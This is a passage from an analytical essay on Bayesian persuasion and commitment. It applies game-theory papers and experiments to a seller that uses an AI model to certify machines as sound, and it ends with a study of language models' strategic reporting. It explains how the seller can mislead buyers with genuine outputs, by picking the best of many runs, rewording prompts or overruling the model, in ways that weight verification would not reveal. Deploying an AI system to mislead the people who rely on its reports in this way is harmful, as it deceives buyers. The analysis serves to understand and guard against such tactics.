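All of this assumes the buyer knows χ. If the seller sets q at 2/7 because χ is 0.8, but the buyer believes χ is 0.75, her posterior is 0.48 and she declines. A cautious seller could publish a fully truthful model instead. The buyer would then buy as long as she believed χ was at least 4/7, and with a true χ of 0.8 the seller would sell 44 of every 100 machines.

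The buyer might also not need to know χ or q. Zhang and Li let a receiver in this position first study a sample of past reports alongside the true states, which a trusted certifier has collected. In the inspection example, she would see that unsound machines got good reports three times in seven. The first four rows of the table would all produce this record, so she could not tell them apart, but she would not need to, because her posterior depends only on the combined rate. However, Zhang and Li assume that the sender cannot influence the sample and that the system does not change afterwards. A seller that did not interfere with the AI while the certifier collected the sample, but overruled it later, would violate both assumptions.

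Fréchette and colleagues tested partial commitment in the laboratory with New York University students. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red and two blue balls. The receiver earned money for guessing the colour, and the sender earned money whenever the receiver guessed red. The sender publicly chose a reporting policy and then, with a known probability, could replace the message after seeing the ball. In this game the threshold for χ is 1/2. To measure how much information the senders gave, they used the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a perfect Bayesian would make.

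| χ | Predicted correlation | Observed, with an ideal receiver | Observed, with the actual receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

Senders kept almost all their influence when they lost a fifth of their commitment (χ = 0.8) but lost nearly all of it when they lost four fifths (χ = 0.2), much as the theory predicts. At χ = 0.8, their public policies were fairly informative, with a correlation of 0.43, but their replacement messages conveyed almost nothing, with a correlation of 0.02. Receivers took the level of commitment into account. When the public policy gave them good reason to guess red, they guessed red 40 percentage points more often under full commitment than at χ = 0.2. When it did not, the difference was only 6 points.

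### Choosing among genuine outputs

The seller can also mislead the buyer without writing any reports itself. Suppose it hosts the published model with q = 3/7, runs it n times on each machine, and sends the buyer "sound" if any run produced that word. The seller then reports an unsound machine as "sound" unless all n runs produce "unsound", so the machine gets a good report with probability 1 − (4/7)ⁿ.

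| Runs per machine | Unsound machines reported "sound" | Buyer's posterior after "sound" | Value of q that would restore sales of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 81% | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.30 | 0.05 |

A single extra run makes the report much less informative. Picking the better of two reports has exactly the same effect as running the model once and letting the seller write "sound" on its own authority for three machines in seven (χ = 4/7 with the original q). If the seller picks the best of ten, the buyer learns almost nothing from the report. Cryptographic proof that an output came from particular weights would not expose this selection, because every report the buyer sees is a genuine output of the published model.

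Selection depends on the same randomness that makes the seller's best policy profitable. Extra runs don't help the seller if the model never calls an unsound machine "sound". They also don't help if the model is truthful and the seller's advantage comes from photographing only four of the seven components, because every run uses the same photographs. Running the model deterministically would also make all the runs agree, but the seller could still take new photographs or reword the prompt, and each new context would give the seller another chance of getting a "sound" verdict.

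The last column of the table shows that a seller known to make n runs can publish a more honest model and still sell 60. In practice the buyer is unlikely to know n, since extra runs are easy to make and don't show up in the report.

### Tests that the buyer never sees

Two recent papers study a sender that can run several tests and show only the results it likes, but cannot forge results. The receiver does not know how many tests the sender ran.

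The earlier example based on Arieli and Stewart gave the seller exactly two hidden tests per machine, but their result also holds when the number is random. Suppose that after each test the seller has a 1/2 chance of being able to run another, so that it runs two on average. The seller uses a test that passes every sound machine and 3/11 (27%) of unsound ones. It runs the test as often as it can and shows the buyer one pass if it gets any. If the buyer took a pass at face value, her posterior would be 0.61. Her posterior is exactly 0.5 because she allows for failures the seller may have hidden. She still buys, and the seller sells 60 machines.

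Arieli and Stewart use the term "punishing action" for the receiver's response that deters the sender from showing anything unexpected. In this case, the punishing action is declining to buy. A punishing action always exists if the sender cares only about what the receiver does, as the seller does.

Arieli and Stewart also work out the largest chance of no test being run at which their result still holds. In the inspection example, it is zero. The buyer has to decline when the seller reports nothing, because otherwise a seller with a bad result would keep quiet. A seller that was unable to test a sound machine therefore cannot sell it, whereas under the best policy the seller sells every sound machine. The loss is small, though, since a seller that cannot run the test on 5% of machines can still sell 57 in 100.

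*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) reaches a less favourable conclusion for the sender. In its model, the sender first runs a public test, whose design and result the receiver sees, and may then run more tests in private. The motivating example is drug companies, which register some clinical trials in advance and run others after approval, when bad results are easier to bury. Publishing an AI model and then experimenting with it in private has a similar structure, if the buyer also sees the result of the first run.

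If the receiver knows how many private tests the sender can run, the sender loses nothing. It can run that many worthless tests and show her all the results to prove it has hidden nothing. If she doesn't know the number, the outcome depends on whether the sender's best policy leaves her with what Dai and colleagues call credible beliefs. A belief is credible if, in every state she still thinks possible, the sender could not do better by revealing that state.

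In the inspection example, both of the buyer's posteriors are credible. At 0, she is certain the machine is not sound, so the seller has nothing left to reveal. At 0.5, she already buys, so proving that the machine is sound would earn the seller nothing extra. The seller can still sell 60 in some equilibrium, whatever the buyer believes about the number of hidden tests.

That changes if the seller can earn more from better news. Suppose the buyer can decline, pay a low price or pay a high price, which earn the seller 0, 2 and 3. She pays the low price if her posterior is at least 1/3 and the high price if it is at least 2/3. With full commitment, the seller would call six in seven unsound machines "sound", leave her posterior at exactly 1/3, and sell 90 machines in 100 at the low price, for a total of 180. But after a "sound" report, a seller that could privately run another test would want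 to run it and show the result only if the machine is sound. Silence would then lower the buyer's posterior below 1/3, and she would decline. If the seller has an even chance of being able to run one private test, it can earn at most about 158 under the formula that Dai and colleagues give for cases like this one, compared with 90 under full disclosure.

Under Arieli and Stewart's result, the seller could earn the full 180 even here. The two papers reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about how the receiver reacts to evidence she did not expect. Arieli and Stewart's main theorem allows her to believe anything after such evidence, so the buyer could see conclusive proof that a machine is sound and still treat it as unsound. Dai and colleagues more plausibly require her to rule out whatever the evidence rules out. In the latest version of their paper, Arieli and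 Stewart add a similar requirement and find that their result then holds under a condition that, for senders like this seller, is equivalent to credible beliefs. The two papers' conclusions therefore match for the original inspection example, and the seller in the two-price version probably can't count on its commitment payoff.

Even in the original example, the seller is not guaranteed to sell 60. Dai and colleagues show that if the receiver does not limit the number of private tests, there is also an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. In the example, the seller would then sell 30.

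An AI's reports meet some of these assumptions easily. The buyer can always decline, and apart from an occasional outage the seller can always run the model at least once. The number of tests is more of a problem because another run costs so little. The buyer has no known limit to reason from, and the seller cannot run a full quota of worthless tests to prove that it has hidden nothing. Both papers also assume that, given the machine's true condition, the results of different tests are independent. But repeated runs on one set of photographs share any errors in the photographs, so ten runs may amount to far fewer than ten independent tests. This limits how much the seller can gain by selecting which results to report.

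The ban on forging results is the condition that AI reports meet least well, because anyone can type the word "sound". The test begins with the machine itself and includes the photographs, so even proof that the word came from the published weights would cover only part of it. Experiments by Fréchette and colleagues suggest how much forgery matters. In some sessions, senders could withhold the ball's colour but could not misstate it. With χ at only 0.2, the correlation for an ideal receiver was 0.89 in those sessions, compared with 0.00 when senders could send any message. A seller that can forge reports has only partial commitment, and it sells nothing unless the buyer believes that at least four reports in seven come from the published model.

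## Does a fixed policy help if the receiver does not know it?

Suppose the seller has permanently installed one model, nobody interferes with its reports, and each report comes from a single run on a full set of photographs. The policy is then fixed and followed, but the buyer doesn't know what it is, either because the seller kept the model private or because she can't understand the published file.

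### Why an unseen policy is cheap talk

Let V(m, ω) stand for the seller's expected payoff when the machine's condition is ω and the buyer reads message m. This depends on how she responds to m. The seller's expected payoff from a policy π is then

Σ_ω p(ω) · Σₘ π(m|ω) · V(m, ω)

Since the buyer cannot see π, her response to each message, and therefore V, does not depend on which policy the seller installs. The sum therefore splits into a separate part for each condition, and the seller maximizes the total by maximizing each part. In condition ω, that means sending only messages for which V(m, ω) is highest. A seller that picked its message after learning the condition would also send only those messages, so its best reply to the buyer's behaviour is the same before and after it learns the condition.

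The buyer's position is also the same in both cases, because she must guess the policy and respond to her guess. In an equilibrium, each side's strategy is a best reply to the other's, so unseen commitment and cheap talk have the same equilibria. Kamenica and Lin define cheap-talk equilibrium this way, with the sender choosing a rule for all states in advance. They note that the stricter definition, which also requires the sender to choose optimally once it knows the state, leads to the same outcomes. The argument fails only if the buyer can see the policy, because then V changes with π.

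In the inspection example, suppose the buyer trusts the seller to use q = 3/7 and buys after every "sound" report. The seller then sells 0.3 + 0.7q of its machines, or 60 in 100 at q = 3/7 and all of them at q = 1, so it installs a model that always reports "sound". The buyer foresees this, keeps her prior of 0.3 and declines, and sales fall to zero. A seller with a truthful model would sell 30 machines in 100 if the buyer knew the model was truthful, but it also sells none if she can't tell that model from one that always reports "sound".

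Real buyers may be less suspicious than this argument assumes. Fréchette and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz in which cheap talk led to extra trade in a market where theory predicted none, partly because the receivers were too credulous. The argument also assumes that the seller chose the policy with the sale in mind. If a developer with no interest in the sale trained the model, the buyer has less reason to expect the worst, although the seller still chooses the model and the prompt.

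### A slightly unreliable view of the policy

The buyer may also see the policy imperfectly, for example by reading a summary that is occasionally wrong. Economists have studied this in a simpler setting, where one firm, the leader, chooses its output before another. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, used the payoffs below, in German marks, with the leader's payoff first.

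| | Follower cuts its output | Follower keeps its output up |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses high output | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader chooses moderate output | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower can see the leader's choice, the leader chooses high output, the follower cuts back, and the leader earns 4.80. If the follower can't see it, moderate output is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower knows this and keeps its output up, so the leader earns only 3.20.

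Now suppose the follower receives a signal of the leader's choice that is right 99% of the time, and is certain that the leader will choose high output. If the signal reads "moderate", the follower assumes it is wrong and still cuts back. The leader then does better by switching to moderate output, because the follower ignores the signal. High output therefore cannot be an equilibrium in which neither side randomises, and in the only such equilibrium the leader gets 3.20. As *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell 1995) found, even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage.

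Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on excluding random strategies. In the table's game with 1% noise, one equilibrium has the leader choosing high output 99% of the time. A follower who sees "high" cuts back, and one who sees "moderate" cuts back 49% of the time. The follower has reason to heed the signal because a "moderate" signal is as likely to be true as false. The leader earns 4.78 on average, almost as much as with perfect observation. Another random equilibrium lies close to the 3.20 outcome, so equilibrium analysis alone does not determine which outcome will occur. Van Damme and Hurkens also offer a theory of equilibrium selection, which picks the equilibrium favourable to the leader.

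Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on 120 economics students at Humboldt University in Berlin. Half played leaders and half followers, with a new partner in each of five rounds. To produce the noise, each leader drew one of 100 numbered chips from an urn, which determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on a sealed envelope. Another 22 students played ten rounds with 10% noise.

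| Chance of a false signal | Rounds | Leaders choosing high output, first round | Leaders choosing high output, last round | High output and follower cuts back, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 69% |
| 1% | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 74% |
| 10% | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 47% |
| 10% | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 61% |

Leaders were cautious at first when the noise was high, but they learned that followers treated the signal as accurate. In the games with noise, followers who saw "high" cut back in 196 of 212 cases. The leaders' last-round choices are consistent with the favourable random equilibrium. The evidence on followers is weaker, because few of them saw a "moderate" signal. Huck and Müller suspect that the game without noise bored its players, which would explain why 1% noise appeared to help.

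Noise may matter even less in the inspection example. Bagwell's argument requires the follower to have a single best reply to each of the leader's choices, but a buyer who faces q = 3/7 is indifferent between buying and declining after "sound". She can therefore make her purchase depend on a noisy signal without being worse off. Suppose an inspector always approves the 3/7 model but also approves an always-"sound" model one time in ten, and the buyer buys only with approval. A seller that switched to the always-"sound" model would sell 10 machines in 100 on average instead of 60, so it has no reason to switch. This works less well if the seller can choose a q slightly above 3/7, because the inspector might be unable to tell it from 3/7. It also requires the indifferent buyer to do what suits the seller.

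### A small cost of looking

Reading a policy takes time and skill, and this is a bigger obstacle than noise. Vardy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, studied a follower that sees the leader's choice perfectly, but only after paying to look. As Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) summarise the result in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, the leader's advantage disappears in every equilibrium where neither player randomises, however small the cost. A follower that is sure what the leader will do has no reason to pay to look, and an unobserved leader chooses moderate output.

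Randomising can preserve the leader's advantage here too. If looking costs 0.08 marks in the game above, there is an equilibrium in which the leader chooses high output 95% of the time, the follower looks half the time, and the leader earns the full 4.80. But *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, including the usual version of this market, a small cost of looking leaves both sides with the same payoffs as if the follower could not see the leader's choice.

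The seller of the machine fares just as badly. Suppose some buyers pay to learn q. They buy only if q is at most 3/7, so the seller sets q at exactly 3/7, since anything lower would lose sales. But at q = 3/7 the reports leave a buyer no better off than declining every machine, so no buyer will pay to learn q, even if the cost is tiny. The policy then has the same effect as one that buyers cannot see. Randomising, for example between q = 3/7 and q = 1, doesn't help the seller, because a buyer who checked would be no better off than declining at either value.

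Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer object that such results require the second mover to have no doubt about what the first mover did. They define the value of information as the difference in payoff, within one equilibrium, between a second mover who sees the first mover's choice and one who doesn't. This value is zero if everyone knows everyone's motives and the first mover doesn't randomise, because seeing the choice only confirms what the second mover already believed. In real life, people nearly always have some doubt about a stranger's motives or good sense. Seeing the choice is then worth something, so some people will pay to see it, and commitment can regain its value.

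In the inspection example, a few honest sellers are enough to create this doubt. Suppose one seller in ten publishes a truthful model on principle, and reading a model costs the buyer 0.02, on the scale where a correct decision is worth 1. A buyer who reads gains 0.3 per machine whenever she finds a truthful model, or 0.03 on average, which more than covers the cost. In equilibrium:

- 40% of buyers read the model, and the rest buy after any "sound" report.
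- One self-interested seller in 18 installs a model that always reports "sound", and the others install q = 3/7.
- Every self-interested seller sells 60 machines in 100. The 3/7 model sells 60 because all buyers accept it, and the always-"sound" model sells 60 because the 60% who don't read buy every machine.

The self-interested sellers recover the full value of commitment because some sellers are honest. If fewer than one in 15 were honest, reading would not be worthwhile, and nothing would sell.

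Morgan and Várdy find that commitment also regains its value if the players are boundedly rational, meaning that they usually choose the better option but sometimes err. This is plausibly because the follower has reason to watch a leader who may err. The value of commitment also depends on what the follower sees. In *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005), commitment loses all its value if the follower pays to see how much effort the leader made. It keeps its value if the follower pays a small cost to see how effective the effort was, because the follower can predict the effort but not its effectiveness. For the same reason, the buyer would rather pay a mechanic to examine the machine, whose condition she cannot predict, than pay an engineer to examine the seller's model.

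### Many buyers and few readers

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but few buyers will study one. Some people will, for reasons such as research or rivalry with the seller, and other buyers may benefit. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer analyse a market game in which the follower sees the leader's choice with probability p. The leader knows p but not whether the follower will see its choice. With their payoffs, the leader commits to high output if p is at least 3/4 and does not if p is at most 2/3. Between these values, there is no equilibrium without randomising.

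In the inspection example, let p be the share of buyers who know q without paying to learn it, and suppose the seller uses one model for all buyers. If all buyers accept "sound" reports at q = 3/7, the seller sells 60 of every 100 machines. If it switched to q = 1, the informed buyers would leave and the rest would buy every machine, so it would sell 100 × (1 − p). The seller therefore keeps q at 3/7 as long as p is at least 0.4, which protects the uninformed buyers as well as the informed ones.

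When fewer buyers are informed, the uninformed buyers have to accept fewer "sound" reports. At p = 0.1, the seller keeps to 3/7 only if they accept no more than one in six, which limits its sales to 15 machines in 100. In general, the seller can sell at most a fraction 1.5p of its machines, up to a limit of 60 in 100. A small informed minority therefore protects only some of the trade. It protects none if the seller can recognise informed buyers and run a different model for the others, which a seller that hosts the model could easily do.

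A single trusted inspector could read the model once and publish q for every buyer, which would raise p from almost nothing to 1 and spread the cost over thousands of sales. The difficulty is who would pay the inspector. Buyers gain nothing from learning that q is 3/7, so they wouldn't contribute even a small fee. The seller gains 60 sales in 100 and would gladly pay, but then the inspector would depend on the party it inspects. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) gives the example of credit rating agencies, which may be tempted to publish higher ratings in exchange for future business.

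An inspector could give buyers a reason to pay by setting a stricter limit, such as approving only models with q of at most 0.2. Buyers would then decide correctly for 86 machines in 100 instead of 70, and the seller would still sell 44. However, the inspector might have difficulty collecting the money, because buyers who hadn't paid could also read a published verdict. The verdict is also itself a message, so the buyer has to know how the inspector reaches it, whether or not the inspector has a stake in the outcome. With a shared inspector, the buyer has to settle this question for only one organisation instead of for every seller.

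### When buyers see only the totals

Sometimes receivers can observe a policy's results without observing the policy. For example, Conitzer (2016) explains in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* that the defender in models of security patrols commits to a random schedule because attackers can watch the patrols many times before they act. The buyer of a single machine cannot watch the seller's AI repeatedly, but she might be able to see how many machines it has called "sound" in total. Similarly, universities often publish the distribution of their grades without revealing how they grade each student.

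Lin and Liu ask how much a sender can achieve if receivers see only how often it sends each message. They call a policy credible if the sender cannot gain by secretly switching to another policy that sends each message as often as the original did. If these frequencies change, receivers can punish the sender by treating its messages as uninformative.

In the inspection example, the seller announces the 3/7 policy, and buyers expect 60% of reports to read "sound". The seller can no longer call every machine "sound", because buyers would see that the total was wrong. It could still label some sound machines "unsound" and pass the same number of unsound ones in their place, but it would still sell 60 machines and gain nothing. The 3/7 policy is therefore credible. Lin and Liu show that every policy is credible if the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, or is the sum of one part that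 depends only on the state and another that depends only on the receiver's action. For such senders, publishing the totals is as good as full commitment.

The result changes if the seller values the cars it doesn't sell. Lin and Liu's main example is a used-car seller with the same numbers as the inspection example. A sale is worth 2 to the seller, an unsold good car is worth 1, and an unsold bad car is worth 0. The announced policy passes all the good cars and 3/7 of the bad ones, for an average payoff of 1.2 per car. But the seller could instead fail all the good cars and pass 6/7 of the bad ones. It would still pass and sell 60% of the cars, but it would keep the good ones, which raises its average payoff to 1.5.

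Buyers foresee this, and no other policy does better. If a message leads to a sale, buyers must think cars with that message are at least as likely to be good as bad. Since only 30% of all cars are good, another message must go to a group with a smaller share of good cars, which don't sell. The seller can then swap good cars from the first group for bad cars from the second without changing how many cars get each message, so no car sells. By the same reasoning, this would happen even if an unsold good car were worth only slightly more than a bad one.

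A school with the same numbers does not have this problem. It gets 2 for placing an able student with an employer and 1 for placing a weak one, so swapping their grades would lower its payoff, and the best committed policy is credible. Lin and Liu generalise these cases with a condition called cyclical monotonicity. A policy is credible exactly when the sender cannot raise its total payoff by taking any set of state-and-action pairs that occur under the policy and passing the actions around among the states in a circle.

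A real machine dealer is more like the car seller than the school, because it can use a sound machine itself or sell it elsewhere. Even in the favourable case, where the seller has no reason to cheat, it has no reason to keep its word either. An AI that ignored the photographs and reported "sound" at random for 60% of machines would produce the same totals. If a proper inspection cost anything, the seller would save money by skipping it, and buyers who realised this would stop buying. Checking totals also requires many machines. Lin and Liu's main model has a continuum of objects, and they show that a large finite number, with a quota for each message, approximates it.

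### A certified record in place of the policy

Records that pair each message with the true state are more informative than totals. In Zhang and Li's August 2026 model of opaque partial commitment, the receiver learns from a certified record of this kind. She begins with a finite list of the systems the sender may have installed, each with a probability.

Suppose the buyer thinks the false "sound" rate, counting any interference by the seller, is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The average is 0.5, which makes her posterior after a "sound" report 0.46, so she declines. She then sees a certified record of two unsound machines, both reported as "unsound". A system with the 0.2 rate produces such a record with probability 0.64, and a system with the 0.8 rate does so with probability 0.04, so she now thinks the 0.2 rate is 94% likely. Her expected false "sound" rate falls to 0.24 and her posterior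 after a "sound" report rises to 0.65, so she buys without needing to read any weights.

In Zhang and Li's model, a public test checks whether the record is good enough. If it is, following the system's recommendations is an equilibrium. If it isn't, communication stops and the receiver acts on her prior. They prove that a large enough sample will very probably pass the test if the possible systems produce distinguishable records and following the recommendations leaves the receiver better off by some margin. The 3/7 policy leaves the buyer indifferent, so it has no such margin. A seller that relies on a certified record therefore has to offer a more honest policy, such as q = 0.2.

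This arrangement relies mainly on the certifier, and not at all on publishing the weights. The certifier vouches for the record and the system behind it, but not for whether the reports are worth following. The model also takes the installed system as given, without showing that a self-interested seller would choose to install it.

### A policy shown in full

In the remaining case, the receiver sees the whole policy in a form she can read. Receivers did so in the full-commitment sessions of the urn experiment by Fréchette and colleagues. The experiment had six versions of the game and 384 students, who each played 25 rounds with changing partners. Senders set their policy by moving one slider for red balls and another for blue, and receivers saw the resulting probabilities before they guessed.

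In theory, the sender should report every red ball and half the blue balls as "red." The senders' actual policies conveyed much less information, with a correlation for ideal receivers of 0.34 instead of 0.50.

Most receivers did not follow Bayes' rule, but they consistently guessed red when the evidence for red exceeded a personal threshold. Because these thresholds varied, stronger evidence persuaded more receivers, and the sender's best policy was more honest than the theoretical one. Fréchette and colleagues calculate that a sender who responded best to the typical receiver would have reached a correlation of 0.60, which corresponds to calling about 37% of blue balls "red" instead of the theoretical 50%. A seller facing buyers like these would also do better with a q below 3/7.

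The senders' choices explain more of the shortfall. When the policy bound them with probability 0.8, 46% of their strategies were close to the prediction, but in another 30% the sender called the ball "red" whatever its colour, both in the public policy and in the private replacement. Fréchette and colleagues call these senders commitment blind, because they chose a public policy as though nobody could see it. The experiment doesn't show whether they misunderstood commitment, misjudged the receivers or found the task too complicated.

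In the sessions that banned false messages, the theory for full commitment again predicts a correlation of 0.50, because a committed sender can stay silent instead of falsely reporting "red". The observed correlation for ideal receivers was 0.77, compared with 0.34 in the sessions that allowed false messages. The ban therefore made a large difference even when receivers could see the entire policy.

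These receivers had an easier task than the buyer. They saw the policy as a few probabilities on a screen and had 25 rounds of practice with full feedback. A buyer with a file of weights would first have to work out the probabilities herself.

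## Can a receiver learn the policy by running the model?

A buyer who has downloaded the weights can estimate the probabilities by experiment. She gives the model photographs of a machine she knows to be unsound, notes whether it reports "sound", and repeats this with other unsound machines until she has a good estimate of q. She can test any state she can describe in a context, as often as she can afford. The runs cost little, so she probably spends most of her money on finding machines whose condition she already knows.

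The buyer who ran the model five times on the machine for sale replaced the seller's report with her own. In this section, the seller still inspects the machine and sends a single report, and the buyer wants to know how far to trust it. We assume for now that the seller runs the published model with the same settings, and that the buyer's test machines resemble the ones the seller sells.

### A hundred unsound machines

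Suppose the buyer tests n unsound machines and the model calls a share r of them "sound". Because r may fall below the true q by luck, she wants a margin of safety. She calculates a 95% upper bound on q, which is a figure that comes out too low only about one time in 20, and she buys only if this bound is no more than 3/7. The usual approximation for the bound is

r + 1.645 · √(r(1 − r)/n)

With 100 trials, the bound reaches 3/7 when r is 0.35. If the buyer accepted the model, a seller using q = 0.35 would sell 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 54.5% of its machines instead of 60%. With 10,000 trials, r can be as high as 0.42, which would raise sales to 59.4%. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so a hundred times as many trials make it about ten times narrower.

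But a seller that set q at 0.35 would fail the 100-machine test nearly half the time, because r comes out above q about as often as below it. It would sell more on average with a more honest model that usually passes. The table shows the q that maximises the seller's average sales if buyers buy nothing when the model fails their test.

| Trials | Highest r the buyer accepts | Seller's best q | Average sales per 100 machines | Buyer's correct decisions per 100 |
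|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.350 | 0.267 | 47 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 0.403 | 0.366 | 55 | 74 |
| 10,000 | 0.420 | 0.406 | 58 | 72 |
| No limit | 3/7 | 3/7 | 60 | 70 |

So the buyer's uncertainty reduces the seller's sales and improves the buyer's decisions. She may lose this advantage if testing costs her even a little, because she has no reason to pay for a test once she is sure of the seller's choice.

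Her 95% rule is also stricter than necessary. A buyer who initially thought every value of q equally likely, and who wanted only the best decision on average, would accept up to 42 false reports in 100.

Honest models take far fewer trials to check. A model with q = 3/7 gets six unsound machines right in a row only 3.5% of the time, so a truthful model could satisfy the 95% rule after six trials. The seller's best policy takes many more because it is exactly at the limit of what the buyer will accept.

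### How much a sender loses while receivers learn

Buyers without the weights can learn from past sales. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) analyses receivers who do this. The sender uses the same policy in every round. In each round the receiver reads a message, acts, and then learns the true state. After a given message, her estimated posterior probability of each state is that state's share of the earlier rounds with the same message.

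Because her estimates are imperfect, she sometimes takes an action that the sender did not want. If the sender's payoff is always between 0 and 1, its expected loss in round k, compared with a receiver who knows the policy, is at most

Σₘ √(p(m)/k) · ν(m)/d(m)

The sum runs over the messages, and each has its own term:

- p(m) is the probability that the sender sends m, and k counts the rounds.
- ν(m) measures how uncertain the true posterior after m is. It is the square root of the sum of y(1 − y), where y is the posterior probability of each state in turn. It is zero if the message settles the state.
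- d(m) is the distance from the true posterior to the nearest one at which the receiver would be indifferent between her action and another. If d(m) is small, a small error in her estimate changes what she does.

In the inspection example, "unsound" proves that the machine is unsound, so its ν is zero and only "sound" contributes to the loss. At q = 3/7, the posterior after "sound" equals the buyer's threshold, so d is zero and the formula gives no limit on the loss. At q = 0.2, the probability of "sound" is 0.44, the ratio ν/d is 2.56, and the bound is 1.70/√k. The seller would make 44 sales per 100 machines, and it loses at most 17 of them after 100 rounds and at most two after 10,000. The true loss is much smaller. A buyer with 100 records would wrongly distrust this model only about once in 200 times, so the seller would lose less than one sale in 100.

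The number of messages matters because the receiver has to learn each one separately. If all messages are equally common and have the same ratio of ν to d, the bound grows with the square root of the number of messages. A seller with four times as many messages would then need four times as many rounds for the same guarantee.

Probine and colleagues also show that persuasion can require more experience than an ordinary leader-follower game, in which the follower has to learn only how often the leader takes each action. They construct a persuasion problem with n equally likely states. The receiver takes the sender's preferred action only if one state is clearly the most likely and none of the others is too unlikely. The sender's best policy uses n equally common messages, one for each state. Each message raises the probability of its state to 1/2 and splits the rest equally among the others,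 so a slight change in these probabilities could change the receiver's action.

With n states, if the sender uses any policy within 1/n of the best, the receiver needs at least on the order of n⁴ rounds before the sender's payoff comes within 1/n of its full value. In a leader-follower game with the same payoffs, on the order of n³ log n rounds are enough. For 100 states, ignoring constant factors, that is 100 million rounds compared with fewer than five million. Persuasion takes longer because the receiver learns only about the message sent in each round, and each message comes up in just one round in n, while the follower has only one distribution to learn and learns about it in every round.

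A buyer who has the weights does not have to wait for unsound machines to come up for sale, and she can run every trial on the states she knows least about. She still needs enough trials for each state. A seller that wants buyers to learn its policy can make this easier by using fewer messages and keeping posteriors away from the threshold.

### When fewer records help the buyer

Sood and Best (2025), in *Frequentist Persuasion*, made a similar assumption about the receiver and asked how the sender would exploit it. The sender chooses a policy in private and sticks to it. The receiver sees K past cases, each a message paired with the true state, and treats the frequencies in them as the true ones. She never considers which policy would suit the sender. An unseen policy is not cheap talk here because her response depends on the records, which depend on the policy.

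Their main example has the structure of the prosecutor and judge, and so of the seller and the buyer. She believes a "sound" report if at least half of the machines with that report in her records were sound. (If she has no record of the message, she goes by her prior and declines.) Let c(q) be the probability that her records lead her to believe it. The seller's average sales are then

(0.3 + 0.7q) · c(q)

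A higher q produces more good reports but makes her less likely to believe them. At q = 3/7, sound and unsound machines with good reports are equally common, so her records are about equally likely to contain more of either kind, however many records she has. Under the textbook policy, the seller therefore sells only about 30 machines in 100, even to a buyer with a million records.

If q is slightly below 3/7, however, a large enough set of records will almost always show a majority of sound machines. Sood and Best prove that, as records accumulate, the seller's best q rises towards 3/7 and its payoff approaches the full-commitment payoff. Applying their formula to the inspection example gives these approximate figures:

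| Records | Seller's best q | Chance that she believes "sound" | Sales per 100 machines | Buyer's correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 30 | 58 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 86% | 40 | 82 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 94% | 47 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 98% | 54 | 75 |
| No limit | 3/7 | 100% | 60 | 70 |

With one record, the seller's AI calls every machine "sound". If the recorded machine was sound, the buyer buys every machine, and otherwise she buys none. With 20 records, the seller has to be much more honest than under full commitment, because an unlucky set of records would ruin its sales. With thousands of records, it can safely move back towards 3/7 and keep the whole gain.

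Sood and Best prove that, for any prior, the sender's policy is most honest at some finite number of records, and they conclude that the receiver is best off with that number. Their proof leaves out how often the receiver believes the report, which also changes with the number of records. This makes little difference in the inspection example, where the sender's honesty and the receiver's payoff both peak at around 20 to 30 records. The result also holds for other ways of estimating probabilities from data, and for some problems with more than two states.

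For any given q, the buyer prefers more records. A small sample helps her only because the seller considers the sample size when choosing q. Releasing the weights may therefore hurt her, because anyone can then run as many tests as they like, and the seller can expect buyers to estimate q precisely.

The buyer doesn't need to learn each machine's true condition. Suppose 80% of unsound machines and 10% of sound ones break down within a year. If the AI calls a group of machines "sound" and 45% of them break down within a year, then half of the group was sound. Sood and Best show that their results still hold with such indirect feedback, as long as the receiver can infer from it how often each state occurs.

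Small samples can also make a well-meaning sender less informative. Suppose a mechanic shares the buyer's interests and could name any of ten equally likely faults. A buyer with five records has only a 41% chance of having seen the word for a given fault. If the mechanic sorted the faults into two groups of five, according to the repair they need, and named only the group, the buyer would have a 97% chance of having seen the right word. Sood and Best find that senders merge states for this reason when there are many states, few records, and little harm in confusing the merged states.

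### A policy measured in 39,569 calls

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) measured the reporting policies of language models using Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model of cheap talk. In that model, the state ω is a number between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an action as close as possible to ω, but the sender wants the action to be close to ω + b, where b is the sender's bias.

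If b is zero, the sender can reveal everything. If b is positive, a precise report is not credible in equilibrium, because the sender would always report a value higher than the true one. The sender can credibly announce only which of several intervals contains ω, and a larger bias allows fewer intervals. With b = 0.12 there are at most two, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1.

The researchers gave each language model the state, the bias and the payoff rule, then asked it for one message. They registered in advance a design of 12,000 calls, with 200 states for each combination of four models, five levels of bias and three prompts. One prompt was neutral, one told the model to maximise its own payoff and one stressed honesty. They later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and two more prompts, bringing the total to 39,569 calls.

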